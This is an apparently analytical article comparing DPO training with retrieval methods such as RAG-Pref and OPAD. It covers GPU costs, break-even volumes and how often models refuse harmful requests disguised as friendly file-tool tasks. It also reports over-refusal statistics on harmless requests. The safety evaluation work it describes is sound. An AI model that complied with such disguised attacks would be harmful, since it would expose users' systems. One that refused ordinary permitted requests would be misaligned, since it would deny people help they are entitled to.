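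The last step uses a determinant to measure variety. For two pairs with signal strengths $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $K$, the determinant is $q_1^2 q_2^2 (1 - K^2)$. It is zero if the pairs are duplicates ($K = 1$) and largest if they have nothing in common ($K = 0$).

They tested the selected pairs on a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Robustness is the average share of attacks that failed, over four sets of harmful requests, while utility averages a test of truthfulness and a test on toxic language:

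| Training data | Robustness | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 52.5% |
| 30,000 random pairs | 81.1% | 54.1% |
| 30,000 selected pairs | 96.6% | 57.6% |
| All 259,000 pairs | 97.7% | 60.3% |

The selected pairs gave about 95% of the full dataset's gain in robustness but only two-thirds of its gain in utility. With a smaller model, Gemma3-1B, the selected pairs did better than the full dataset on both measures. The Llama model refused 15.7% of harmless requests after training on the selected pairs and 16.3% after training on all of them, so its gain in robustness didn't come from refusing everything.

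The process took 114 minutes on four A800 GPUs: 24 minutes to read the pairs, 15 seconds to select from them and 90 minutes to train for three epochs. Training on all the pairs took about 12.9 hours. Selection made DPO 6.8 times as fast, which would reduce its break-even volume against retrieval by a similar factor. Selection didn't reduce the labelling cost, since all 259,000 pairs already had labels. Zhang and colleagues didn't test it, but a company could in principle select pairs first and pay for labels afterwards, because step 3 uses squared values that depend little on which response won.

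Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work as well outside safety. In their data, the preferred response often refuses a request and the dispreferred one complies, so the two differ sharply. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active selection with random choice for DPO on freshly generated responses and found random choice hard to beat. Selection can also be expensive, because many methods need scores from GPT, a reward model or people (*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, 2025).

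A small dataset must also contain good responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that if the best kinds of response are missing from the pairs, the DPO loss does not directly make them more likely. A company that chooses pairs only for sharp contrast could end up pairing mediocre answers with terrible ones.

### Tuning and failed runs

The cost of a single run is the full cost only if the trainer already knows which settings to use. Mahadik and colleagues found a gap of about 295 Elo points between the best and worst settings for the 4-billion-weight model, enough for the best to win about 84.5% of direct comparisons. The best settings improved on the SFT model by 176 points, while the worst left the model below its starting point.

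Settings from another project may not help. For models with 8 and 14 billion weights, the settings that worked best on Dolci were the worst of the nine tested on UltraFeedback. The ranking of settings on chat benchmarks also reversed between the two smallest models and the three larger ones. This reversal casts doubt on the approach in *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, which tuned the settings on a 0.6-billion-weight model and reused them for models up to 14 billion.

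Validation loss, the loss on held-back pairs, was also a poor way to choose settings. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the settings with the lowest validation loss gave the worst results on chat benchmarks. A trainer therefore has to evaluate each candidate on real tasks. In this study, evaluation took 3,395 GPU-hours, compared with 8,454 for training.

One epoch of DPO on 60,000 pairs of 600 tokens breaks even with retrieval after about 144,000 responses if retrieval would add 1,000 tokens to each prompt. If the company has to train with nine combinations of settings, that rises to about 1.3 million responses, not counting evaluation.

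Stopping weak candidates early saves some of this compute. The rankings became informative after 20–30% of training, although they were less reliable for larger models. With 17 candidates, training all of them to 30% and finishing only the highest-ranked one would take the compute of 5.8 full runs instead of 17.

Published totals usually leave out part of the search. The 11,849 GPU-hours that Mahadik and colleagues report exclude SFT and jobs that crashed or were cancelled. Olmo 3's 56 days include learning-rate sweeps but mostly cover applying a finished recipe to the 32-billion-weight model. They exclude the earlier work of developing that recipe, which Ettinger and colleagues did on models with 7 billion weights or fewer.

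## A timed comparison on one GPU

The GPU-hours reported for published DPO runs cover only training and don't provide a direct comparison with retrieval. Halloran timed DPO, RAG-Pref and OPAD on the same GPU, with the same model and test prompts. RAG-Pref's preparation was 7,824 times as fast as DPO's, but the DPO model then answered the test prompts faster. At the measured speeds, it would make up for its training time within roughly 38,000 responses.

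### The test

The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It ran on one NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. Its task was to refuse harmful requests that sound harmless, such as a polite request to search system logs for passwords.

Halloran derived these requests from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. From about 34,000 relevant entries, GPT-4o picked 1,150 attacks that a model with ordinary file tools could carry out, and rewrote each as a friendly request. Halloran kept 115 for testing and used the other 1,035 for training, together with 1,035 harmless requests that Claude wrote and Halloran checked by hand.

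For an attack, the preferred response is a fixed refusal message and the dispreferred one carries out the attack. For a harmless request, the preferred response uses the right tool and the dispreferred one uses its opposite, for instance writing to a file instead of reading it. Halloran reports 4,410 pairs in total. It isn't clear how 2,070 requests produce that number, which may be a misprint for 4,140, or two pairs per request. A misprint would not change the measured hours.

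DPO training used QLoRA with rank-16 matrices on every linear layer, a learning rate of 0.0000005 and 15 epochs. Halloran left most other settings at their defaults, so the reference model ran again in every epoch. Computing its scores once and reusing them would have shortened training by a quarter to a third, based on the operation counts given earlier.

Each method used the largest batch that fitted in memory:

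| Method | Preparation | Answering the test prompts | Memory per response in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13.3 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.3 GB |
| RAG-Pref | 0.0017 hours (6 seconds) | 1.8 hours | 1.7 GB |
| OPAD | none | 5.4 hours | 7.2 GB |

The ratio of 7,824 is 13.3 divided by 0.0017. Halloran rounded both figures, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 7,600 to 8,100. It is also very sensitive to small differences in indexing time that hardly matter in practice. If building the index had taken a minute instead of six seconds, the ratio would have fallen to about 800.

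### Break-even from the measured hours

RAG-Pref took 0.4 hours longer than DPO to answer the test prompts, so it would take about 33 test runs to offset DPO's 13.3 hours of training. After one run, DPO has used 14.7 GPU hours, including training, and RAG-Pref has used 1.8. After 100 runs, the totals are 153 for DPO and 180 for RAG-Pref.

If each run produced ten responses to each of the 115 prompts, the 33 runs produced about 38,000 responses, which a support assistant that gives 2,000 responses a day would reach in 19 days. If each run produced one response per prompt, the total is about 3,800, which the assistant would reach in two days.

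Rounding affects this estimate more than the headline ratio, because the calculation divides by a small difference between two rounded numbers. The 1.4 hours could be anything from 1.35 to 1.45, and the 1.8 from 1.75 to 1.85, so the gap is between 0.3 and 0.5 hours. Break-even is therefore between 27 and 44 runs, or 30,000 to 51,000 responses at ten per prompt.

In Halloran's test, OPAD took 5.4 hours per run, almost four times the DPO model's 1.4 hours, and used over five times as much memory per response. The extra 4 hours per run would equal DPO's training time after 3.3 runs, or about 3,800 responses at ten per prompt. Zhu and colleagues, who invented OPAD, measured a smaller slowdown. On two A800 GPUs with 7-billion-parameter models, OPAD took 0.073 to 0.074 seconds per token, against 0.037 to 0.038 for ordinary generation, and used no more memory. Halloran had rewritten the original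 code, which handled one response at a time, to process batches. The rewrite may have used extra memory to gain speed, so the 5.4 hours is the time for that version of OPAD. If OPAD had only doubled the 1.4 hours, the extra time would have equalled DPO's training time after about 10,900 responses.

### One response per prompt or ten

Halloran calculated every refusal rate from ten responses per prompt, sampled with some randomness. The description of the timing test mentions only the 115 prompts, and the results table doesn't give the number of responses, but the hardware offers a way to check how many were generated.

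The GPU has to read all 28 gigabytes of the model's weights from memory each time it adds one token to every response in a batch. NVIDIA gives the L40S's memory bandwidth as 864 gigabytes per second, so each response can gain at most 31 tokens per second. The weights leave about 20 gigabytes of memory free, enough for 15 responses at 1.3 gigabytes each.

At ten responses per prompt, the DPO model had to write 1,150 responses in about 77 batches. It had 65 seconds for each batch, enough for at most 2,000 tokens per response. At one response per prompt, it had eight batches and over ten minutes for each, enough for 19,000 tokens per response. A reasoning model is much more likely to write 2,000 tokens than 19,000 in reply to a two-sentence request.

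RAG-Pref's extra time also fits 1,150 responses better than 115. The extra 0.4 hours is 1.25 seconds per response for 1,150 responses, but 12.5 seconds for 115. By the earlier estimate for LoRA, this training run took about $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or $7 \times 10^{13}$ per second over 13.3 hours. At that speed, the model would read 1,000 extra prompt tokens in 0.4 seconds, so an overhead of 12.5 seconds per response would be hard to explain.

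One figure is evidence against ten responses per prompt. A cache of 1.3 gigabytes would hold about 6,600 tokens, and 77 batches of responses that long would have taken at least 4.6 hours. But the software also needs memory for other things, and a single very long response could have caused the peak in memory use, so ten responses per prompt is still more likely. Halloran has published the code and the evaluation set-up, so anyone with the same GPU could repeat the test and count the responses.

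### Why retrieval cost more than its operations suggest

For the same training run, with LoRA and the reference model running in every epoch, the operation count gives a break-even volume of about 119,000 responses if retrieval adds 1,000 tokens. The measured hours give 38,000, about a third of that. For an assistant that gives 60,000 responses between policy changes, DPO would therefore take fewer GPU hours than retrieval, even though the operation count is lower for retrieval.

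Memory probably explains part of the gap. At 1.7 gigabytes per response, only 11 RAG-Pref responses fit on the GPU at once, compared with 15 for DPO, so the same work takes more batches. Larger batches evidently bring less than a proportional gain, though. Scaling time in proportion to memory per response gives 1.83 hours for RAG-Pref, almost exactly what Halloran measured, but at least 7.8 hours for OPAD, which took 5.4.

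RAG-Pref's responses may also have been shorter than DPO's, because RAG-Pref made this model refuse more often and a refusal is usually shorter than a set of instructions. If so, retrieval would add more than 0.4 hours for responses of equal length. Counting the tokens each method generated, or timing the untuned model, would have separated the effect of retrieval from that of response length.

These hours also measure the GPU's total working time, not how long a customer waits. Generating 15 responses in one batch may take less time overall than generating them separately, but make each customer wait longer.

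### Whether training needed 15 epochs

The 13.3 hours depend directly on the number of epochs, and 15 is far more than most published DPO runs use. In the 2025 paper that introduced RAG-Pref, Halloran explained that the choice came from combining Zephyr's settings with those of LIMA, a 2023 project that trained a model on a small set of carefully chosen examples. LIMA used SFT, so its settings may not suit DPO.

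The 2025 paper also extended training on this model to 90 epochs. The training loss levelled off within the first 15, and refusals improved little with 30 or 90, so training beyond 15 was largely wasted. Halloran didn't report a shorter run, which would have shown whether a company could save money by training for fewer than 15 epochs.

The loss levelled off early, but this is only weak evidence that fewer epochs would be enough. Every attack in the training data has the same preferred response, so the model can learn to favour that one message without learning to recognise attacks. Loss on held-back pairs is a poor guide to when to stop training, as it is to which settings to use. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) found that stopping when this loss was lowest gave a worse model.

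Other projects with small datasets have trained for much less time. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) used the same learning rate and LoRA rank as Halloran but trained for only two epochs on 8,000 pairs. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model for three epochs on about 1,000 pairs, at ten times Halloran's learning rate. The closest match is *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), which tuned a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, also with rank 16 and weights compressed to 4 bits. The model's forecasting accuracy levelled off at the fourth epoch, but the learning rate was a hundred times Halloran's. *RAGR* (2026), which applies DPO to product recommendations, usually got its best results with a moderate number of epochs.

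The Adam optimiser moves each weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate, so one epoch at ten times the rate can move the weights about as far as ten epochs at the original rate. The public Zephyr recipe for QLoRA uses ten times Halloran's rate for a single epoch. One epoch might well have been too little at Halloran's rate, but one to four might have been enough at a higher rate.

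Assuming that training time is proportional to the number of epochs, the measured hours give these break-even volumes:

| Epochs | Training time | Break-even, ten responses per prompt | Break-even, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13.3 hours | 38,000 | 3,800 |
| 4 | 3.5 hours | 10,200 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2.7 hours | 7,600 | 760 |
| 1 | 0.9 hours | 2,500 | 250 |

If one epoch were enough, the support assistant would recover the training time in just over a day, and the headline ratio would fall from 7,824 to about 520.

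### What the timing leaves out

The hours exclude labelling, but DPO and RAG-Pref used the same data, so labelling doesn't affect the choice between them. At the earlier estimate of $2 each, 4,410 human labels would have cost $8,820. Halloran avoided most of that expense by having language models write the requests.

The search for good settings does affect the choice, because the 13.3 hours cover only one finished run. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tried three values of $\beta$ for its DPO models. A company that did the same here would need about 40 hours of training, which would raise break-even to 115,000 responses. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) also chose $\beta$ by a sweep, then trained for one to four epochs and kept the checkpoint that scored best on held-back questions. Halloran's 90-epoch run would have taken about 80 hours at the measured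 speed. RAG-Pref also has settings to tune, such as the number of examples, but each attempt needs only a few seconds of indexing and another test run.

Prompt caching could also change the result, though it saves much less for RAG-Pref than for a fixed set of examples. The test may also have made RAG-Pref look faster than it would be in ordinary use, where a customer usually wants one answer. If the software processed each prompt once and generated ten responses from it, the time spent processing the examples was shared across all ten.

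Halloran timed only the 14-billion-weight model. The break-even volume predicted from the operation count is the same for any model size, but the effect of memory depends on how much memory the weights leave free. On this GPU, a 1-billion-weight model would leave about 46 gigabytes free, so RAG-Pref's longer prompts would limit its batch size far less. A 32-billion-weight model wouldn't fit without compression.

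The table also omits the combination of DPO and RAG-Pref, which refused the most attacks. Using both takes time for training and extra time for the longer prompts. After 33 runs, when each method alone has used about 60 hours, the two together would have used about 73, assuming retrieval slows the tuned model as much as the original. The combination always takes more time than either method alone, so only better responses could justify it.

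## Whether DPO or retrieval changed behaviour more

In Halloran's tests, RAG-Pref made most models refuse disguised attacks far more often than DPO did. On general questions, the two methods did about equally well when both started from the same SFT model. However, the refusal comparison used only one DPO recipe, and its learning rate and preference pairs may both have limited how much DPO changed the models' behaviour.

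### Refusals on five models

The test used the 115 held-back attacks, which are harmful requests in innocent wording, and sampled ten responses to each. A small classifier looked for refusals. If it found none, a second judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, checked the response again. (That model was also one of the five under test.) DPO, SafeDPO and RAG-Pref all drew on the same training data. The table gives the percentage of responses that were refusals:

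| Model | Untreated | DPO | SafeDPO | RAG-Pref | DPO and RAG-Pref | SafeDPO and RAG-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 31 | 40 | 28 | 58 | 88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32 | 45 | 47 | 63 | 74 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 43 | 45 | 95 | 97 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14 | 15 | 13 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16 | 18 | 19 | 64 | 68 | 64 |
| Average | 22 | 30 | 33 | 62 | 71 | 77 |

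Retrieval changed Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour far more than DPO did. DPO raised the model's refusal rate from 35% to 43%, while RAG-Pref, the retrieval method, raised it to 95%. Using both added only two points to that. DPO had almost no effect on the two DeepSeek models, which write out their reasoning before answering, but RAG-Pref raised their refusal rates by 45 and 48 points.

Llama-3.2-1B is the exception. DPO alone reached 31% and RAG-Pref alone 28%, while the two together reached 58%. With only 115 attacks, chance could easily shift either rate by about 4 points, so DPO's lead alone is weak evidence. But in Halloran's 2025 paper, DPO also beat retrieval by a stricter measure on two versions each of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B. Small models may be worse at following instructions about examples in a long prompt. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma has only 2 billion weights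 and did better with retrieval. OPAD also raised Llama-3.2-1B's refusals to 59%.

The dispreferred examples were essential. Ordinary retrieval, which used only the preferred store, lowered refusals for Llama-3.1-8B and the 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model. The 2025 paper suggests this happened because the preferred store contained only harmless requests, while the attacks were in the dispreferred store. Ordinary retrieval therefore prompted the model to stay close to examples of an assistant doing as it was asked.

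The training and test attacks came from the same source, so a stored attack may closely resemble the one in a query. Attacks from another source would be a harder test, perhaps especially for retrieval, which depends on finding similar examples.

### What SafeDPO changes

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, adapted DPO to data that label each response as safe or unsafe. If the preferred response in a pair is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair. It also subtracts a constant $\Delta$ from the margin $m$ whenever a safe response is compared with an unsafe one, so the loss for that pair becomes

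$$-\log \sigma(m - \Delta).$$

A pair with margin $m$ then has weight $\sigma(\Delta - m)$ in the gradient. The pair in the earlier example had a margin of 0.5 and a weight of 0.38 under DPO. With $\Delta = 2$, its weight would be 0.82, so training would keep increasing its margin for longer.

In Halloran's data, the preferred response to an attack is always a refusal, so SafeDPO had nothing to swap or discard and differed from DPO only in giving more weight to the attacks. Kim and colleagues found that the swapping and discarding mattered most, and that ordinary DPO with the added constant was less safe than SafeDPO. This helps explain why SafeDPO's average of 33% was barely above DPO's 30%.

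SafeDPO and DPO differed greatly only for Llama-3.2-1B with retrieval, where SafeDPO reached 88% and DPO 58%. That gap is surprising, and a second training run of each would show whether it is reliable.

### When all ten responses must refuse

An attacker can send a request again after a refusal, and a single success may be enough to gain access to a computer. Halloran's 2025 paper therefore emphasised strict refusal, which counts an attack as refused only if the model refuses it in all ten responses.

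Even the best results look less secure by this measure. Llama-3.1-8B with both DPO and RAG-Pref refused in 97% of its responses, but its strict refusal rate was 79.8%, so it complied at least once with about one attack in five. With RAG-Pref alone, the strict rate was 73.4%. Adding DPO therefore raised the strict rate by 6.4 points, more than the two points it added to the average refusal rate.

The gap was wider for the 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model. With RAG-Pref, it refused in 64.3% of its responses but strictly refused only 19.3% of the attacks. If each response had an independent 64.3% chance of being a refusal, only about 1% of attacks would get ten refusals in a row. The strict rate was much higher than that because the model refused some attacks almost every time and others rarely. Adding DPO raised the strict rate to 24.8%.

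Across eight models, Halloran gives average strict refusal rates of 6.7% for DPO, 12.2% for RAG-Pref and 24.1% for the two combined. The DPO figure can't be an ordinary average. Llama-3.1-8B reached 34% after DPO and Llama-3.2-1B reached 23.9%, so the average would be at least 7.2% even if the other six models had scored zero. The paper also gives an average of 8.5% for the untreated models, which would mean DPO lowered refusal rates, although it reports an average improvement of 87%. The results for individual models are better evidence than these averages.

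### Harmless requests

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the attacks, so it matters whether these models still helped with ordinary requests. The 2025 paper tested them on 171 harmless requests. With DPO, RAG-Pref or both, every model complied in all ten responses to nearly every request.

However, the choice of judge makes this result partly circular, because Halloran looked for a judge that would find no refusals among the responses to these harmless requests and rejected judges that found some. The second judge could overturn a verdict of refusal on a harmless request but only a verdict of compliance on an attack, and both rules make the results look better.

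The harmless requests were also everyday tasks with file tools. Harmless requests that sound dangerous are harder to answer, and Kim and colleagues' tests of SafeDPO show that training can make a model worse at answering them. SafeDPO partly or fully refused 12.4% of the safe questions in XSTest, which resemble dangerous ones. DPO refused 4% when trained on judgements of harmlessness and none when trained on judgements of helpfulness. On the dangerous questions, SafeDPO always gave safe responses, while the DPO model trained on harmlessness did so 81.5% of the time and the one trained on helpfulness 14.5%.

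RAG-Pref could have a similar problem, because it retrieves dispreferred examples for every query. A harmless request about a log file would reach the model with the two stored attacks that most resemble it and an instruction to avoid responding that way. The 2025 test detected no harm from this, but it wasn't demanding. Claude wrote the harmless requests and GPT-4o wrote the attacks, so a model could have told them apart partly by style. The 2026 paper reports refusals only for attacks.

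### General questions

To compare the methods on general questions, Halloran used versions of Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback and took the retrieved examples from the same dataset. The paper mostly compares RAG-Pref with other training-free methods, and many of its gains are on models that had already gone through preference training. A fair comparison with DPO has to start both methods from the SFT model:

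| | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 9.44% | 14.17% | 5.74 |
| DPO alone | 12.86% | 14.46% | 6.00 |
| RAG-Pref on the SFT model | 10.87% | 14.48% | 6.01 |
| DPO with ordinary retrieval | 16.83% | 21.81% | 6.12 |
| DPO with RAG-Pref | 19.50% | 24.82% | 6.19 |

DPO led by two points on the unadjusted win rate, and the other two scores were practically equal. On this evidence, a company choosing one method for a general assistant would have little reason to prefer either for quality and could decide on cost.

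On AlpacaEval 2, with scores adjusted for length, each method alone improved on the SFT model by about 0.3 points, while the two together improved on it by 10.7. On MT-Bench, the combined gain of 0.45 was slightly less than the sum of the separate gains.

After the adjustment, ordinary retrieval accounts for 7.4 of the 10.4 points that RAG-Pref added to the DPO model here. Good examples alone seem to help when the task is to write a good answer, but they were harmful in the attack tests, where following the examples meant complying.

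Changing the training method made a bigger difference than adding retrieval. Reinforced token optimisation (RTO), which combines ideas from DPO and PPO to reward individual tokens, had an unadjusted win rate of 31.3% without retrieval, compared with 19.5% for DPO with RAG-Pref. Adding RAG-Pref to the RTO model raised its win rate by only three points. Retrieval may therefore help less as training improves, although the PPO and SimPO models gained about as much from it as the DPO model did.

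OPAD scored below the untreated models throughout these tests, but Halloran ran it with a principle meant to prevent harmful answers. That principle has little to do with most general questions, so the scores are weak evidence against OPAD.

### Whether the DPO runs were a fair test

Halloran concludes that DPO has only a limited ability to teach models to refuse these attacks. But both the 2025 and 2026 papers used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, only a tenth of the rate in the public Zephyr recipe for QLoRA. Hugging Face trained the original Zephyr at the lower rate, but with full fine-tuning.

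The tenfold difference matches the general rule in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* that LoRA typically needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. The *Primer* adds that people often keep the old rate by mistake when they switch. In the company's experiments, the best learning rate hardly depended on the rank, which Thinking Machines attributes to the way LoRA scales its added matrices. The choice of rank 16 therefore doesn't justify a lower learning rate.

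Other researchers who trained LoRA matrices with DPO chose much higher rates:

- *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) searched from $10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for four models, two of them with LoRA. The best rates were between $10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 20 to 1,000 times Halloran's.
- *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) selected $10^{-4}$ for matrices of rank 16, using held-back examples.
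- *The Value Axis* (2026) used $5 \times 10^{-5}$, also at rank 16, to make an 8-billion-weight model favour one item in a list. It chose that item 27% of the time before DPO and 88% afterwards.
- *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model on 2,540 pairs for three epochs. A rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ was too slow to reach a good solution, while $5 \times 10^{-5}$ made training unstable on pairs that involved refusals.

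Research on LoRA in supervised training supports the same conclusion. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) tested eight learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ on mathematics, and plain LoRA did best at $10^{-4}$. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), tuning the learning rate improved results far more than tuning the batch size, so the learning rate is the natural setting to check first.

The case against Halloran's rate is weaker than these comparisons make it look, because the run was so long. It made about 15,000 updates, compared with about 955 in the Zephyr QLoRA recipe. If all the updates pushed a weight in the same direction, Halloran's run could move it 1.6 times as far as the Zephyr recipe:

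$$\frac{15{,}000 \times 5 \times 10^{-7}}{955 \times 5 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 1.6.$$

If the updates pushed in random directions, the distance would grow with the square root of their number, and Halloran's run would move the weight about 0.4 times as far. The true figure is probably in between. By the same measure, the DPO runs in *Towards Spec Learning* could move a weight only an eighth as far as Halloran's, despite a learning rate ten times as high, because they made fewer than 200 updates.

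Halloran's longer run is also evidence that too little training doesn't explain DPO's small effect. After either 30 or 90 epochs, the 14-billion-parameter model's strict refusal rate had only doubled, from about two of the 115 attacks to about four, while RAG-Pref raised it more than tenfold. If the learning rate had simply been too low, six times as many epochs should have helped. This evidence isn't conclusive, because more steps at a low learning rate aren't always equivalent to fewer at a higher one.

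In the other check, Halloran trained Llama-3.2-1B with nine alternatives to the standard DPO loss, including EXO, and none matched the standard loss's 31.4% refusal rate. All the runs used the same learning rate, so a rate that was wrong for the standard loss could have reduced refusals with the alternatives too.

### Pairs that miss the model's usual answer

The preference pairs may have been a bigger problem than the learning rate. DPO works best on responses the model might write itself, but the dispreferred response in each attack pair is a sequence of tool calls that GPT-4o produced. In the published examples, untreated models instead comply in friendly prose, offering to help and explaining what they will do, and the pairs contain no answers like these.

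Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model responds to an attack with a refusal 20% of the time, friendly compliance 70% of the time and bare tool calls 10% of the time. Training on the pair cuts the tool calls to 0.1%. If the other two responses share the freed probability in proportion, refusals rise to only 22% and friendly compliance to 78%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is now 0.47 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.49, so the training log would show progress even though the model still complies most of the time.

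This would explain why the loss levelled off early and why extra epochs had so little effect. It also fits the results for the two DeepSeek models, which DPO changed least. They normally reason at length before they answer, and neither a direct refusal nor a list of tool calls looks like the start of that reasoning.

RAG-Pref is probably affected less than DPO when the preference data comes from another model. A model that reads a stored attack can recognise its purpose, even if it would have worded its own response differently. If so, retrieval has a practical advantage for companies that use such data.

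Two experiments would separate these explanations. One would repeat DPO at several learning rates up to about $10^{-4}$. The other would keep the original learning rate and replace the tool calls with each model's own compliant answers to the training attacks. Both would need a harder set of harmless requests, because stronger training could also make the models refuse too much. Other researchers could run either experiment with small changes to the code Halloran released.

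DPO has taught refusal well in other work, such as Zhang and colleagues' safety tests. Those tests used different attacks and models from Halloran's, so they can't show how DPO would do in his setting, but they make it unlikely that DPO is generally unable to teach refusal. Halloran's results are sound evidence that RAG-Pref beat one particular DPO recipe by a wide margin on most models, but much weaker evidence about how well DPO could do after tuning.

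### Whether retrieval reminds the model

Most models refused more often with both DPO and RAG-Pref than with either alone, although the two methods used the same data. Halloran attributes this to the retrieved examples acting as a "test-time reminder" of the training.

On average, RAG-Pref helped tuned and untreated models about equally, raising refusals by 41 points in the models tuned with DPO and by 39 in the untreated ones. If retrieval worked mainly by drawing on what a model had learned from DPO, it should have helped the tuned models more. Only Llama-3.2-1B gained much more after DPO, 27 points instead of 13. For the other four, the gain was about the same or slightly smaller, although Llama-3.1-8B had little room left to improve.

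A simpler explanation is that the retrieved attacks help the model recognise the request as an attack, while DPO makes it readier to refuse. The 2025 store supports this, because it held harmless requests and attacks but no refusals for the model to copy. The 2026 paper describes a preferred store that includes the refusal message, but the average refusal rates agree wherever the two papers overlap, so they probably report the same runs. In Halloran's published example, the small Llama model hesitated and then complied when it had only retrieval, but refused when retrieval was added after DPO. This fits the explanation, though one example is weak evidence.

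The AlpacaEval 2 results give more support to the idea that retrieval reminds the model of its training data. RAG-Pref raised the length-adjusted win rate by 10.4 points after DPO but by only 0.3 after SFT. However, the SFT model had also trained on UltraFeedback, so a reminder could have helped it too. Preference training may instead have made the model better at using examples in its prompt, whether or not it had seen them before.

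Splitting the preference pairs in half would test whether retrieval works by reminding the model of its training. A researcher could train a model with DPO on one half, then retrieve examples from either half. If retrieval works as a reminder, examples from the half used in training should help more. If examples from the unseen half help just as much, a company could train on a small, carefully chosen set of pairs and leave the rest in the retrieval store.

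## Experiments on prompt examples against tuned weights

Examples in a prompt can replace much of what SFT teaches a model for answering single questions, but they work less well in multi-turn conversations. Most of this research is only indirect evidence on the choice between DPO and retrieval, because the studies usually put the same few examples before every query and compare the results with SFT or a complete training pipeline. Two of the studies below include a DPO model, and only one of those also retrieves examples for each query.

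### Three fixed examples on an untuned model

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first asked what tuning changes. They had a tuned Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 questions and checked how the untuned version ranked each token the tuned one chose. The untuned model ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Most of the other tokens were stylistic, such as "However" or the start of an apology, and the two models differed most at the beginning of a response. If tuning mostly changes style, a few examples in the prompt might have the same effect.

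URIAL, a prompting method, puts a general instruction and three fixed examples before every query. Each example pairs a question with an answer in ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where it suits the question, and a short summary. One answer is a refusal to help torture a friend who stole money, followed by other advice. The prompt takes 1,011 tokens, compared with 543 for a version with one example and 2,026 for a version with eight.

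GPT models graded the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety. Untuned Mistral-7B with URIAL averaged 4.63, while the version its developer tuned with SFT averaged 4.44. Llama-2-70B also scored slightly higher with URIAL than after RLHF (4.74 against 4.67), but Llama-2-7B scored lower (4.33 against 4.47). These models date from 2023, and URIAL has done much worse against the tuned versions of later models.

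### Why retrieved examples lost to fixed ones

Lin and colleagues also tried retrieval. For each query, they searched 800,000 question-and-answer pairs for the most similar questions and put those pairs in the prompt. Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, ran a similar comparison. Both used an untuned Llama-2-7B and the same six qualities, although the judges differed:

| Examples in the prompt | Lin and colleagues | Hua and colleagues |
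|---|---|---|
| None | 2.90 | 2.98 |
| Fixed, in their original style | 3.18 | 3.31 |
| Retrieved for each query, in their original style | 3.72 | 3.38 |
| Fixed and restyled (URIAL) | 4.33 | 4.15 |
| Fixed and restyled (RIDE) | n/a | 4.16 |

Fixed examples did better than retrieved ones only when someone had rewritten the fixed examples in a better style. When both kinds kept their original style, retrieved examples did better in both studies. Neither study retrieved from a store of restyled examples, which might have worked best. A company could create such a store by having a language model rewrite every entry once.

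Hua and colleagues also retrieved from a pool of only 40 examples, so the nearest one could still be far from the query. In Lin and colleagues' test, more than half of URIAL's lead over retrieval came from safety, where URIAL scored 4.29 and retrieval scored 2.17. URIAL's prompt always contains an example of a refusal, which a search may not return.

RIDE automatically builds a fixed prompt. It measures how much each candidate example raises a judge's scores on 50 questions, has GPT-4o restyle the best candidates, and searches for a good set of three. Its scores were close to URIAL's, 0.10 points higher with Mistral-7B, 0.01 higher with Llama-2-7B, and 0.03 lower with OLMo-7B. A more useful comparison is between two RIDE prompts with Llama-2-7B, which scored 4.45 for safety when one of the three examples was a refusal and 2.81 when all three were informative answers. Including the refusal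 lowered helpfulness only from 4.09 to 3.95. A retrieval system could probably get most of this benefit by keeping one refusal permanently in the prompt and retrieving the other examples.

### URIAL on newer models

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, which consists of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. They compared it with the official tuned version of each model:

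| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned | Average, URIAL | Average, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 | 6.13 | 8.00 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

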